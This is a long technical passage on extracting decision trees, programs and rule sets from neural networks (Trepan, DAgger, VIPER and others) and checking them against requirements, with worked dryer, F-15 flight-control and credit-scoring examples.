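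An ordinary decision-tree learner divides its data at every fork, so the lowest forks depend on a handful of examples. Trepan, which learns a tree from a network's answers, instead sets a minimum number of examples for each node, which was 1,000 in the original experiments. If only 40 training examples reach a node, Trepan draws another 960 inputs from a model of the training data, all meeting the conditions on the path to that node, and records the network's class for each.

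With these examples, Trepan looks for the single condition that best separates the classes. It then tries to improve this condition by turning it into an M-of-N test, adding one condition at a time and either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, adding "moisture below 2 per cent" to "temperature above 65 °C" can give a test that requires at least one of the two conditions, or a test that requires both. Because the search starts from the best single condition, parity is probably as hard for Trepan as for C4.5.

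Trepan expands the highest-scoring leaf first. A leaf's score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those for which the tree's answer differs from the network's. A leaf that receives 40 per cent of inputs and differs on 5 per cent of them scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. One that receives 10 per cent and differs on 30 per cent scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so Trepan expands it first. Trepan stops expanding a leaf once it can establish with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. It also stops growing the tree at the user's size limit.

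Craven and Shavlik tried Trepan on four datasets, using networks with at most 40 hidden units and trees with at most 15 forks. The table compares Trepan's trees with the networks and with C4.5 trees learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | C4.5 forks | Trepan forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
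| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees extracted from the network were more accurate than the trees learned from the data on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on three. The fork counts make Trepan's trees look slightly simpler than they are, because one fork can hold several conditions. Trepan's ten forks for protein-coding DNA contain 36 conditions, still far fewer than C4.5's 155.

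The fidelity figures are less impressive to an inspector. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed on one test example in seven. Such a tree may be a good classifier, but it is weak evidence about the network.

### What the extra queries add

Craven tested the parts of Trepan by removing them one at a time on six classification tasks. Without the extra queries, fidelity was clearly lower on three tasks, about the same on two, and considerably higher on the sixth, which used telephone data. Trepan's model generates these queries by drawing each feature separately, but the features in the telephone data depend heavily on one another, so many of the queries were misleading. The same could happen with a dryer, where air temperature, heater power and moisture change together.

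Drawing inputs evenly from the whole range, instead of from the model, lowered fidelity on three tasks. But the test examples came from the same source as the training data, so the comparison favoured queries that resemble that data. Craven notes that sampling evenly is reasonable if the aim is uniformly high fidelity over all inputs. That aim is closer to what a safety inspector wants, since dangerous readings are often rare.

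Craven also applied Trepan to a network that Crites and Barto had trained to run four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. The network decided for each car whether to stop or continue. Trepan built a tree from 16,623 decisions recorded over 30 simulated hours. The tree had only four forks and agreed with the network on 89 to 92 per cent of decisions under three traffic patterns. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions about equally, so they probably mattered little.

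### When each action changes the next input

All the elevator test states came from runs with the network in control. If the tree ran the elevators instead, its wrong decisions could lead to situations the network never produced, and the fidelity figure would not cover them. This is a general problem with copying controllers that work in a feedback loop.

Suppose we log a dryer network for a month and fit a tree to the log. The network never lets the air get warmer than 66 °C, so the log has no examples of what it does at 69 °C. When the tree controls the dryer in a simulation, it leaves the heater on slightly too long, and the air reaches 69 °C. If the tree responds badly to this reading, the air gets even hotter.

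*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the copy can do than the expert. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps in a run. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the copy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to about T²ε. T is squared because the copy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at each of the T steps, and up to T further steps can then go wrong.

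In the worst case, the copy never recovers from its first mistake, and every later action is wrong. If the dryer takes a reading every five seconds, an hour has 720 steps. With ε = 0.001, the copy has 99.9 per cent fidelity on the log, but we would expect about 207 wrong actions in an hour. We would expect only 2.6 in a six-minute run, so a run ten times as long has about 80 times as many mistakes. If mistakes did not affect later readings, the hour would have 0.72 wrong actions on average. In many real processes, mistakes have less effect than in this worst case, but we cannot tell from the log alone whether that is true of a particular process.

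### DAgger: querying where the copy goes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to deal with this problem. It works as follows.

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy to them.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Find out what the expert would do in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to the data and fit a new copy to all the data so far.
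5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the copy that does best in validation.

Copying only the logged actions is known as behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning with an interactive data-collection loop. After a few rounds, the data include the kinds of situations where the copy goes wrong and the expert's actions for recovering from them.

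DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra loss is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now measured on the states that the copies themselves visit. If the process recovers from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for behaviour cloning.

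Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human player supplying the correct steering. More laps of data did not improve behaviour cloning, because the player's laps were all similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the behaviour-cloning copy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its runs did not show how to get unstuck. The copy trained with DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck because DAgger queried the expert on the stuck positions.

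Using a network as the expert makes DAgger much easier, because the network can automatically label the recorded states that a person would have to label by hand. However, DAgger also has to run unfinished trees, and no manufacturer would let one control a real dryer. The trees have to run in a simulator instead, and errors in the simulator affect which states the method queries.

The procedure also uses part of the tree for states that only the copy reaches. This is useful to an inspector who wants to study the whole feedback loop with the tree in place of the network, but less useful to one who only wants to know what the network does in normal operation.

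### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and the network, although many hardly matter. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains the tree with more weight on states where a mistake has serious consequences.

VIPER is designed for networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a controller by trial and error so that it collects as much reward as possible. Such a controller is called a policy. Let V(s) be the total future reward if the network controls the process from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the total if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. The cost of action a is then V(s) − Q(s, a). VIPER weights each state by the cost of the worst possible action:

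w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose that in the dryer V is 100 at 50 °C and the worst action there lowers the total to 99.5, so the weight is 0.5. At 69 °C, V might be 90 and leaving the heater on might lower the total to 40, so the weight is 50. When VIPER fits the tree, it then draws a recorded state at 69 °C a hundred times as often as one at 50 °C.

The loop is DAgger's with one extra step.

1. Run the network M times and record the states and its actions.
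2. Draw a new sample from all the data so far, choosing each state with probability proportional to w(s).
3. Fit a decision tree to this sample with CART, a standard tree-learning program.
4. Run the new tree M times, record the states it reaches and the network's action in each, and add these pairs to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N trees, then return the one that performs best in cross-validation.

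Some training methods produce no Q-function. For networks trained this way, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. The weight is then large where the network gives one action a much higher probability than another. This substitute is sensible only if those are also the situations where a mistake has serious consequences.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an identity. The reward a copy loses over a run equals, on average, the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps of the run, where a is the copy's action. Disagreements with the network therefore add nothing to the loss when Q(s, a) equals V(s), however often they happen.

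They also give an example in which selecting a copy by fidelity would mean choosing the worse one. In a long corridor, the network walks left and takes an exit just before the far end, which earns the full reward. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the network only at the exit, but it walks past and earns nothing. Another copy always goes right, so it disagrees almost everywhere, yet it reaches a different exit with nearly the same reward.

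The weighting gives a better theoretical bound than DAgger's because it removes the separate factor u. If a copy is accurate in the critical states, the bound no longer counts mistakes it could have made there. The proof covers Q-DAgger, a more general algorithm that requires a convex loss function. Decision trees do not have one, so VIPER applies the idea to them as a heuristic, without a guarantee.

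### What the VIPER trees achieved

The first experiment used the Atari game Pong. The network saw the screen, while the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. Both achieved the perfect score of 21. VIPER's tree had 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967 for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong works internally, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. Instead, they checked its robustness by calculating how far the inputs can move from a given state before the tree changes its action. This took under three seconds for each of five random states. For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a program for proving properties of networks, on a different Pong network. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

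To prove a property of the whole game, "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" uses a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that scored the maximum of 250, matching the network's average over 50 games. The logic solver Z3 still found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

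Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two ways, by adding a node to the top of the tree or by lengthening the paddle. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, but they could not tell whether it had others.

In cart-pole, a standard test problem, the controller pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. A tree with three nodes, meaning one question and two answers, earned the perfect reward of 200 while moving the cart to the right. Z3 proved that the pole stays within its limit, but only for the first ten steps and a linear approximation of the physics.

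A stronger property is stability, which means that the pole always settles back to upright from nearby positions. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, although both had perfect rewards. Bastani and colleagues then extracted another three-node tree, this time from a classical control algorithm instead of a neural network. They proved that this tree was stable near the upright position, using a polynomial approximation of the physics.

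Harder control problems need larger trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) still had about 1,800 forks per agent at a depth of 15. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) tries to shrink trees after they are extracted.

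### Programs as a richer rule language

A decision tree with fixed answers is a clumsy way to describe smooth control. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracts short programs instead. The user supplies a sketch of the program's general form, and a search fills in the details so that the program imitates the network.

For a car-racing simulator, the sketch allowed if-then choices between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard industrial formula that sets an action based on the current deviation from a target, the deviation accumulated over time, and how fast the deviation is changing. One program for the accelerator picks one of two target engine speeds, depending on whether the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and then applies the formula. It uses two of the 29 available sensors, and an engineer can read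 it at a glance. Rules of this kind can also depend on past readings.

The search used DAgger's idea of querying the network on states that the program reaches. When Verma and colleagues left this out, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could complete a lap. With it, the search found a program that drove a lap of the easier track in 61.6 seconds, compared with 54.3 seconds for the network. On the harder track, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds and the network took 1 minute 50 seconds.

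The program steered more smoothly than the network and completed all four tracks that neither had trained on, while the network crashed on each of them. The program is therefore an attractive controller but a poor description of the network, since an inspector who tested only the program would miss the crashes. The proofs also apply only to the program. One shows that if the engine-speed readings barely change, the acceleration command cannot change by more than 0.49 from one step to the next.

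*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a later method, which found simple programs that could swing up a pendulum almost as well as the original controllers.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) later tested these methods on a much larger scale, extracting about 40,000 policies from existing networks. They compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger on classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The extracted policies were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees and small ReLU networks. They scored each policy by its average reward over 100 runs, on a scale from random behaviour to the original network's performance.

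DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on the classic problems and the robots. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), which extracts trees for groups of cooperating controllers, supports this result. It leaves trees fitted without data from their own runs out of its main comparison because they did so much worse than the others.

There is less evidence for weighting examples by how much a wrong action would harm performance. Q-DAgger did best on Atari, but only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games. Kohler and colleagues could not use it with every network, because some common training methods, such as PPO, do not provide the Q-function it needs.

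Perfect scores like those of 2018 are typical only of easy problems. Kohler and colleagues found that copies almost always matched the network on classic control, but on average fell short on the robots and Atari games, even with the best extraction method. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER matched a PPO network on cart-pole, but scored 0.55 against the network's 0.97 on DoorKey, where the controller has to find a key and open a door, and 164 against 283 on a simulated moon landing.

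A small tree may use its few nodes badly when it has to imitate a complicated policy, as *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. Newer extraction methods can do better. MoËT, for example, beats VIPER on both fidelity and reward, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

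The form of the rules can matter more than the extraction method. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) turned networks into ordered lists of logical rules about objects, such as keys and doors. Nine rules learned on an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid also worked on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, with average rewards of 0.947 and 0.988. Decision trees that referred to grid coordinates received no reward on the new sizes.

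This advantage disappears when the inputs are plain sensor readings, as they are for most industrial controllers. On cart-pole, the rule list did not beat the decision trees in any of 15 training runs. Garrido-Merchán also proved that dividing each sensor's range into B bands shrinks the disagreement in proportion to 1/B, but that a slanted boundary can then need on the order of Bᵈ⁻¹ interval rules for d sensors. With 20 bands, this is roughly 8,000 rules for four sensors and 3.2 million for six.

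In the same work, the bound on lost reward depends heavily on which mistakes are counted. The general bound is 2Rε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step, ε is the disagreement rate and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000Rε. Total reward ranges from −100R to 100R, so the loss can never exceed 200R, and the bound is useful only if the rules and the network disagree less than 1 per cent of the time.

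Garrido-Merchán therefore calculated the actual loss from each disagreement, on a task with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to query the network on every one. The resulting bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter and was informative in all 15 training runs. An inspector could do the same for a controller with few enough states if they had an accurate model of the process.

Continuous outputs are still hard to copy with rules. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree that copies a smooth cart-pole controller can choose from only a limited number of force levels. The network holds the pole upright, but the tree keeps switching between levels, so the pole swings slightly around the upright position. Similarly, a dryer's heater that keeps switching between power levels might still meet a temperature limit but wear out the equipment.

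*ORCAID* (2026) extracts oblique rules from networks with continuous outputs and compares them with ordinary trees and two other rule learners, RuleFit and Cubist. To test whether the rules are useful, it mirrors a rule for one side of a symmetric situation so that it also applies to the other, then overrides the network with the mirrored version. If the reward rises, the network was handling that side badly. ORCAID's rules generally exposed such weaknesses more effectively than the other models' rules, and did so with fewer parameters.

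## Checking extracted rules against written requirements

An inspector can rarely compare extracted rules with a regulation line by line, even though both look like ordinary language. The rules refer to readings and thresholds, such as 65 °C or 3 per cent moisture, while a regulation may refer to safe operation or fair treatment. Someone has to translate each clause of the regulation into the terms of the rules before checking it, and some clauses cannot be translated.

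### From a clause to a counterexample

The check has four steps.

1. Restate the clause as a condition on inputs and outputs.
2. Search each rule for an input that breaks the condition.
3. Test the whole rule set for contradictions and gaps.
4. Trace each finding back to its clause.

Take the clause "The heater is off whenever the air is above 70 °C". If T is the air temperature, the restated condition is that for every possible input with T > 70, the power is 0. Suppose the dryer network has yielded four rules:

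A: If T is above 72, the power is 0.

B: If T is above 60 and at most 71, and the moisture is at least 3 per cent, the power is 10 to 20 per cent.

C: If T is above 60 and at most 71, and the moisture is below 3 per cent, the power is 0 to 10 per cent.

D: If T is at most 60, the power is 20 to 100 per cent.

Rule A always switches the heater off and rule D never applies above 70 °C, so neither can break the condition. Rule B breaks it for every input between 70 and 71 °C with at least 3 per cent moisture. Rule C might break it, because its output band includes powers above 0. The set has no contradictions, since no input falls under more than one rule, but it has a gap between 71 and 72 °C, where the clause applies.

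For interval rules, the search in step 2 only compares end points. Oblique rules need linear programming, and more complicated conditions need a logic solver such as Z3. Contradictions between interval rules are also quick to find. Two interval rules contradict each other only if their conditions overlap in every measurement and their outputs have no value in common. A set of 300 rules has 44,850 pairs, which a computer can compare in moments. Gaps are harder to find because the solver has to search for an input that meets none of the conditions, which can become slow with many rules and sensors.

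A breach found in the extracted rules may not exist in the network, but one query can check whether it does. The inspector gives the network a reading of 70.5 °C and 4 per cent moisture. If the network outputs 15 per cent power, the breach is real, however low the fidelity of the rules. If it outputs 0, rule B is wrong at that point. When the search finds no breach, no single query can confirm that result, and confirming it for all inputs can take a lot of computation.

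In step 4, the inspector records the clause, the restated condition, the rule, the offending input and the network's answer together. When a regulation changes, this record shows which checks need to be repeated.

### Four kinds of requirement

The clause about the heater is a limit on outputs, and the procedure above suits such limits well. Many requirements are of other kinds.

Some requirements are conditions over time, such as "the air is never above 70 °C at two readings in a row". Checking this one, like any requirement on the whole feedback loop, also requires a model of the dryer. Suppose that between readings the air gains 0.1 °C for each percentage point of heater power and loses 1 °C to its surroundings. Suppose also that the four rules have been corrected to allow up to 100 per cent power when the air is at 60 °C or below, up to 20 per cent when it is above 60 °C but not above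 70 °C, and none when it is above 70 °C.

Air at 60 °C or below can reach at most 60 + 10 − 1 = 69 °C by the next reading. Air at 70 °C can reach at most 70 + 2 − 1 = 71 °C. The heater is then off, so the next reading is at most 70 °C. The requirement therefore always holds if the air starts at 71 °C or below. But if the dryer loses only 0.5 °C between readings, the air can reach 71.5 °C, and the next two readings are 71 and 70.5 °C. The same rules then break the requirement because of a small error in the model.

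For larger systems, engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "within three steps". A program called a model checker then tests the requirements by exploring every state the system can reach. Its input must include both the rules and the process.

Statistical limits restrict how often something happens, as in "the network rejects at most one good batch in a thousand". Rules can show which batches the network would reject, but not how common those batches are, so these limits should be tested on representative data. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand requires at least 2,995 independent good batches with no rejections.

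Lending law has a similar but vaguer requirement. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to all methods of evaluating credit applicants. According to the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a lender that wants its credit-scoring system to qualify as statistically sound must revalidate it "frequently enough" to keep it so. The commentary suggests calculating the share of late payers in each band of scores, or comparing recent applicants with those in the original validation. Both methods need fresh data, but the lender doesn't have to extract rules from the system to use them.

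The remaining kind consists of duties on people and records. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), from the examination manual of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for Regulation B, gives several examples. A lender must usually notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Notice of a refusal must be in writing and must either give the specific principal reason or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for it.

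Extracted rules cannot show whether a lender met these duties, because they describe how the network turns application data into a decision. The date on a letter is not part of that calculation, so the inspector has to look at the letters. Similarly, in a tablet factory, even a perfect rule set for the dryer is no evidence that anybody wrote a validation protocol or investigated last month's deviation.

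A single clause can also combine several kinds of requirement. The revalidation clause contains a statistical standard (the system must still predict risk soundly) and a duty (somebody must check this periodically). Splitting such clauses before translating them keeps a reviewer from marking the whole clause as met when only one half has passed.

### What vague words leave open

Translating a clause often requires interpreting it. Regulation B's treatment of age is a good example because the regulator has published a more precise version of its general standard. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but requires it to treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. The comment adds that if the system gives points for age categories, older applicants must get at least as many as the most favoured younger category.

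The addition specifies which younger applicants to use for the comparison, which the general standard leaves open. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 points to those aged 30 to 44, 40 points to those aged 45 to 61, and 35 points to those aged 62 or over. The scorecard fails because the oldest applicants get fewer points than the highest-scoring younger category, even though they get more than the average of the three younger categories, which is 25.

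A neural network has no separate points for age, because the effect of age can depend on every other input. The natural translation uses a score s(x, a), where a is the applicant's age and x stands for everything else in the application. The condition is then

s(x, a) ≥ s(x, b) for every x, every a of 62 or over and every b under 62.

This is a condition on pairs of inputs, so the search has to compare rules with each other instead of checking them one at a time. It also involves at least four decisions that an inspector would have to defend.

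One question is whether the condition must hold for every applicant or only on average. Suppose the network gives older applicants five points more than identical younger ones if they own their home, and three points fewer if they rent. If 80 per cent of older applicants are owners, the average effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3, or 3.4 points in their favour. The formula above still fails, because it must hold for every applicant and the older renters score lower. But the comment refers to older applicants "as a class" when it discusses separate scorecards for different ages, which fits the average reading better.

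Another decision is whether to count breaches that involve people who could not exist. For example, changing only the age of a 65-year-old who has spent 40 years in the same job can produce a 25-year-old with the same 40 years. Such breaches may not matter, but excluding them means writing down which combinations of attributes can occur.

The inspector must also decide what counts as treatment. Rules that only predict "accept" or "reject" can't show that older applicants pay higher interest. Extraction has to start from the output the clause covers, so it may be too late to identify that output once the rules exist.

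The hardest decision comes from the comment's exception for separate scorecards. A lender may use one card for applicants in their twenties and another for everybody else. Because the second card covers a wide range of ages, including older applicants, the system does not legally count as scoring age. A 25-year-old could then get a higher score than an otherwise identical 65-year-old, and the formula would report a breach where the CFPB sees none. The formula misses the exception because it covers only inputs and outputs, not how the lender built the system. It is unclear how the exception should apply to a single network that behaves like two scorecards.

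A solver cannot make any of these decisions. It gives a definite answer to whichever version it receives, so the inspector should keep the reasons for the choice with the result.

### The F-15 trial

In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004), part of a NASA-funded project, Darrah, Taylor and Skias compared extracted rules with the requirements documents for an experimental flight-control system. NASA had flown the system's software on a modified F-15. The system used neural networks to estimate stability and control derivatives, which describe how the forces and moments on the aircraft respond to changes in its motion and control surfaces. A pre-trained network supplied baseline values. A second type, the dynamic cell structure (DCS) network, kept learning in flight so the system could adapt to failures such as a faulty actuator.

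Each neuron in a DCS network represents a point in the input space. The neuron nearest to an input responds most strongly to it, and all the inputs nearest to one neuron make up its cell. The network can add neurons as it learns, so the cells change over time. Darrah and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the extraction to track how the network develops.

Their method produces one rule per cell. It collects the training inputs that belong to the cell, finds the smallest and largest value of each measurement, and joins these intervals with "and", which forms a box around the training examples. The "then" part is a category or, for continuous outputs, another set of intervals. The published algorithm does not specify whether those output intervals come from the training data or from the network's own answers. This matters because intervals taken from the training data would describe the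 data instead of the network.

Darrah and colleagues first tested the method on the Iris data, a standard set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They trained on 120 flowers, tested on the other 30, and repeated this until every flower had been in a test set. The rules agreed with the network on 82 per cent of the flowers and disagreed on about 27 of the 150. This is low fidelity for such a small and easy problem.

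Some of the disagreement comes from the shape of the boxes. Suppose one neuron is at (0, 0) and another at (2, 2). The boundary between their cells is the slanted line where the two coordinates add up to 2. If the first cell contains training examples at (1.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.5), its box includes the point (1.4, 1.4). But this point is nearer to the second neuron, so the rule assigns it to the wrong cell. Darrah and colleagues wanted to replace the boxes with shapes that follow the cells more closely, but expected the descriptions might become as hard to understand as the network's weights.

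For the flight experiment, they used data from an F-15 simulator to train a DCS network for each of five aerodynamic coefficients. The network for the pitching moment had four inputs and four outputs. The table shows the conditions in its three published rules and the range of one output, cma. Some figures are rounded.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.73926 to 0.7738 | 0.77404 to 0.78946 | 0.78455 to 0.8178 |
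| Altitude | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| Alpha (angle of attack) | 2.1508 to 2.4619 | 1.8323 to 2.1414 | 1.2545 to 1.8311 |
| Beta (sideslip angle) | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
| Output cma | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |

The first cell ends at Mach 0.7738 and the second starts at 0.77404, so none of the three rules covers Mach 0.7739. There are similarly narrow gaps in altitude, between about 20,264 and 20,271, and in angle of attack, between 2.1414 and 2.1508. The boxes also leave much larger regions uncovered because they lie roughly along a diagonal, with altitude and angle of attack falling as the speed rises. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0.75 and an altitude of 20,000 is well within the overall range of both measurements but outside all three boxes. Together, the boxes fill about 8.5 per cent of the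 smallest single box that contains them. Boxes from other cells may cover some of the rest.

The network has no such gaps, since every input has a nearest neuron. The gaps arise because the method only draws boxes around the examples it was given. An inspector who relied on these rules would have no rule to check for states between the boxes, even though the network still produces outputs there.

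Darrah and colleagues compared the rules with two project documents, the software requirements and the interface specification. They mainly compared the input ranges in the rules with the ranges the requirements permit, which they say could reveal a fault. For instance, if a programmer initialises the first two neurons at zero, a cell might extend to values outside the range in which the aircraft is supposed to fly. Mach number and altitude should never be zero in flight, so any rule whose range includes zero for either should be investigated. These checks are sensible, but Darrah and colleagues present the violations as possibilities and don't report how many they found.

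They also suggest using the rules where a requirement is vague, as in "the derivatives should change smoothly from one region to the next". The published rules show how difficult this is. The ranges of cma in cells 2 and 3 don't overlap. Their nearest ends are about 0.0006 apart and their farthest ends about 0.2 apart. Crossing from one cell to the other could therefore change cma negligibly or by a large amount, and the rules don't show which. To check smoothness, someone would have to state the largest acceptable change and then query the network on both sides of the boundary.

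Darrah and colleagues give no fidelity figure for the flight data, explaining that accuracy is harder to measure there than for the flowers. They planned to examine how much of the input space the rules cover and how far the boxes differ from the cells. The trial therefore shows that engineers can compare extracted rules with a requirements document and ask useful questions, but it gives no reason to trust the answers for the flight network.

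Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation*, went further and argued that rule extraction fits the basic definition of a formal method because it uses formal logic to make network software easier to examine. This is reasonable for exact rules, such as the linear regions of a ReLU network, but too strong for the DCS boxes, which don't match the network's cells exactly. Darrah and colleagues proposed using a model checker as a further step. It would rigorously prove facts about the boxes but would not address the difference between the boxes and the cells.

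According to the publisher's description of *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2005), no standards then existed for verifying and validating systems based on neural networks. NASA's verification facility had commissioned the research to produce a guide.

### The lending trial

Loan decisions are easier to check than flight control in one respect, because the decision on one applicant does not feed back into the next. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) used three collections of real loan records to extract rules from networks that sorted applicants into good and bad risks. They extracted the rules with NeuroRule, Trepan and Nefclass, which produces fuzzy rules. Their comparison also included C4.5 and logistic regression, a standard statistical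 method for credit scoring. They wanted to help credit managers explain individual decisions, and concluded that extracted rules and decision tables are powerful tools for this.

In a follow-up paper, *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues from the same team print the rule set for Bene1, a collection of 3,123 loans from a major Benelux lender. The rules use only seven of the 33 inputs in the data. Each of the five rules classifies the applicant as bad, and a default classifies everyone else as good.

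Every rule applies only to applicants with savings of at most €12.40. Such an applicant is a bad risk in any of these cases:

- They work in an economic sector labelled C.
- They want cash for more than 12 months and have been a client for at most three years.
- They want cash for more than 12 months and own no property.
- They want cash or a second-hand car, have an income above €719, own no property and have been a client for at most three years. (This case combines two of the rules.)

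Mues and colleagues describe the extracted rule sets as very accurate on independent test data. Someone inspecting the network would instead need to know the rules' fidelity, which is how often they give the same output as the network.

### How decision tables expose gaps and conflicts

Mues and colleagues turned the rules into a decision table, in which each column is one combination of conditions and the bottom rows give the decision. Every possible applicant fits exactly one column, so a column without a decision is a gap in the rules, and a column with two different decisions is a conflict.

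We can see this with three of the attributes from the paper's small example and two invented rules: "if savings are high, accept" and "if the applicant owns no property and has been a client for at most three years, reject". Here the table's rows and columns are swapped, so each combination is a row.

| Savings | Owns property | Years as client | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | At most 3 | Accept |
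| High | Yes | More than 3 | Accept |
| High | No | At most 3 | Accept and reject |
| High | No | More than 3 | Accept |
| Low | Yes | At most 3 | None |
| Low | Yes | More than 3 | None |
| Low | No | At most 3 | Reject |
| Low | No | More than 3 | None |

Both rules seem sensible when read separately, but together they leave three of the eight combinations undecided and contradict each other on a fourth.

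Full tables grow quickly. The table for Bene1 had 192 columns, and the one for a public collection of German loans had 6,600. A program can merge neighbouring columns that lead to the same decision and reorder the conditions so that more columns merge. This reduced the tables to 14 and 11 columns without changing any decision.

Mues and colleagues point out that the Bene1 table has no missing rules and no inconsistencies. This is to be expected, because all five rules reach the same conclusion, so they can't contradict each other, and the default fills every gap. The default also makes gaps harder to notice, because an applicant who matches no rule gets a loan automatically. An inspector would do well to build the table without the default first and ask whether each empty column should lead to acceptance.

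The Bene1 table is more useful for finding odd decisions. Its last column accepts everyone with savings above €12.40, whatever their income, loan or history. Two other columns are stranger, because together they can reject an applicant for having a higher income. For example, the rules accept an applicant with an income of €700 but reject one with an income of €800 when both are outside sector C, want cash for 12 months, have €10 in savings, own no property and have been clients for two years.

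A lender might well have a policy that a higher income never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and the decisions on this pair of applicants would break it. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that staff had examined poorer applicants more carefully, so those who received loans were unusually reliable. The extraction could also have introduced the oddity. Querying the network on both applicants would show whether the network treats them this way, but few people would think to check without the table.

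Mues and colleagues also drew the rules as decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can rejoin. This reduced the number of questions for Bene1 from 12 to 9 and made no difference for the German loans. If we fix the order of the conditions and remove all redundancy, two rule sets that always make the same decisions produce the same diagram. After retraining a network, a lender could extract new rules and compare their diagram with the old one to tell at once whether the rules differ in substance or only in wording.

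### Protected traits and their stand-ins

A rule set that never mentions a protected trait does not necessarily comply with discrimination law. Regulation B's prohibited grounds include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. Under the Federal Reserve's commentary, age is the only one of these that a scoring system may use as a variable.

A list of the network's inputs is enough to check for forbidden variables without extracting rules, and it is better evidence than the rules would be. Extraction methods often drop inputs with a small effect, so a network might use marital status in a few cases without it appearing in the extracted rules. This is a realistic worry because Mues and colleagues name marital status among the typical characteristics in credit-scoring data.

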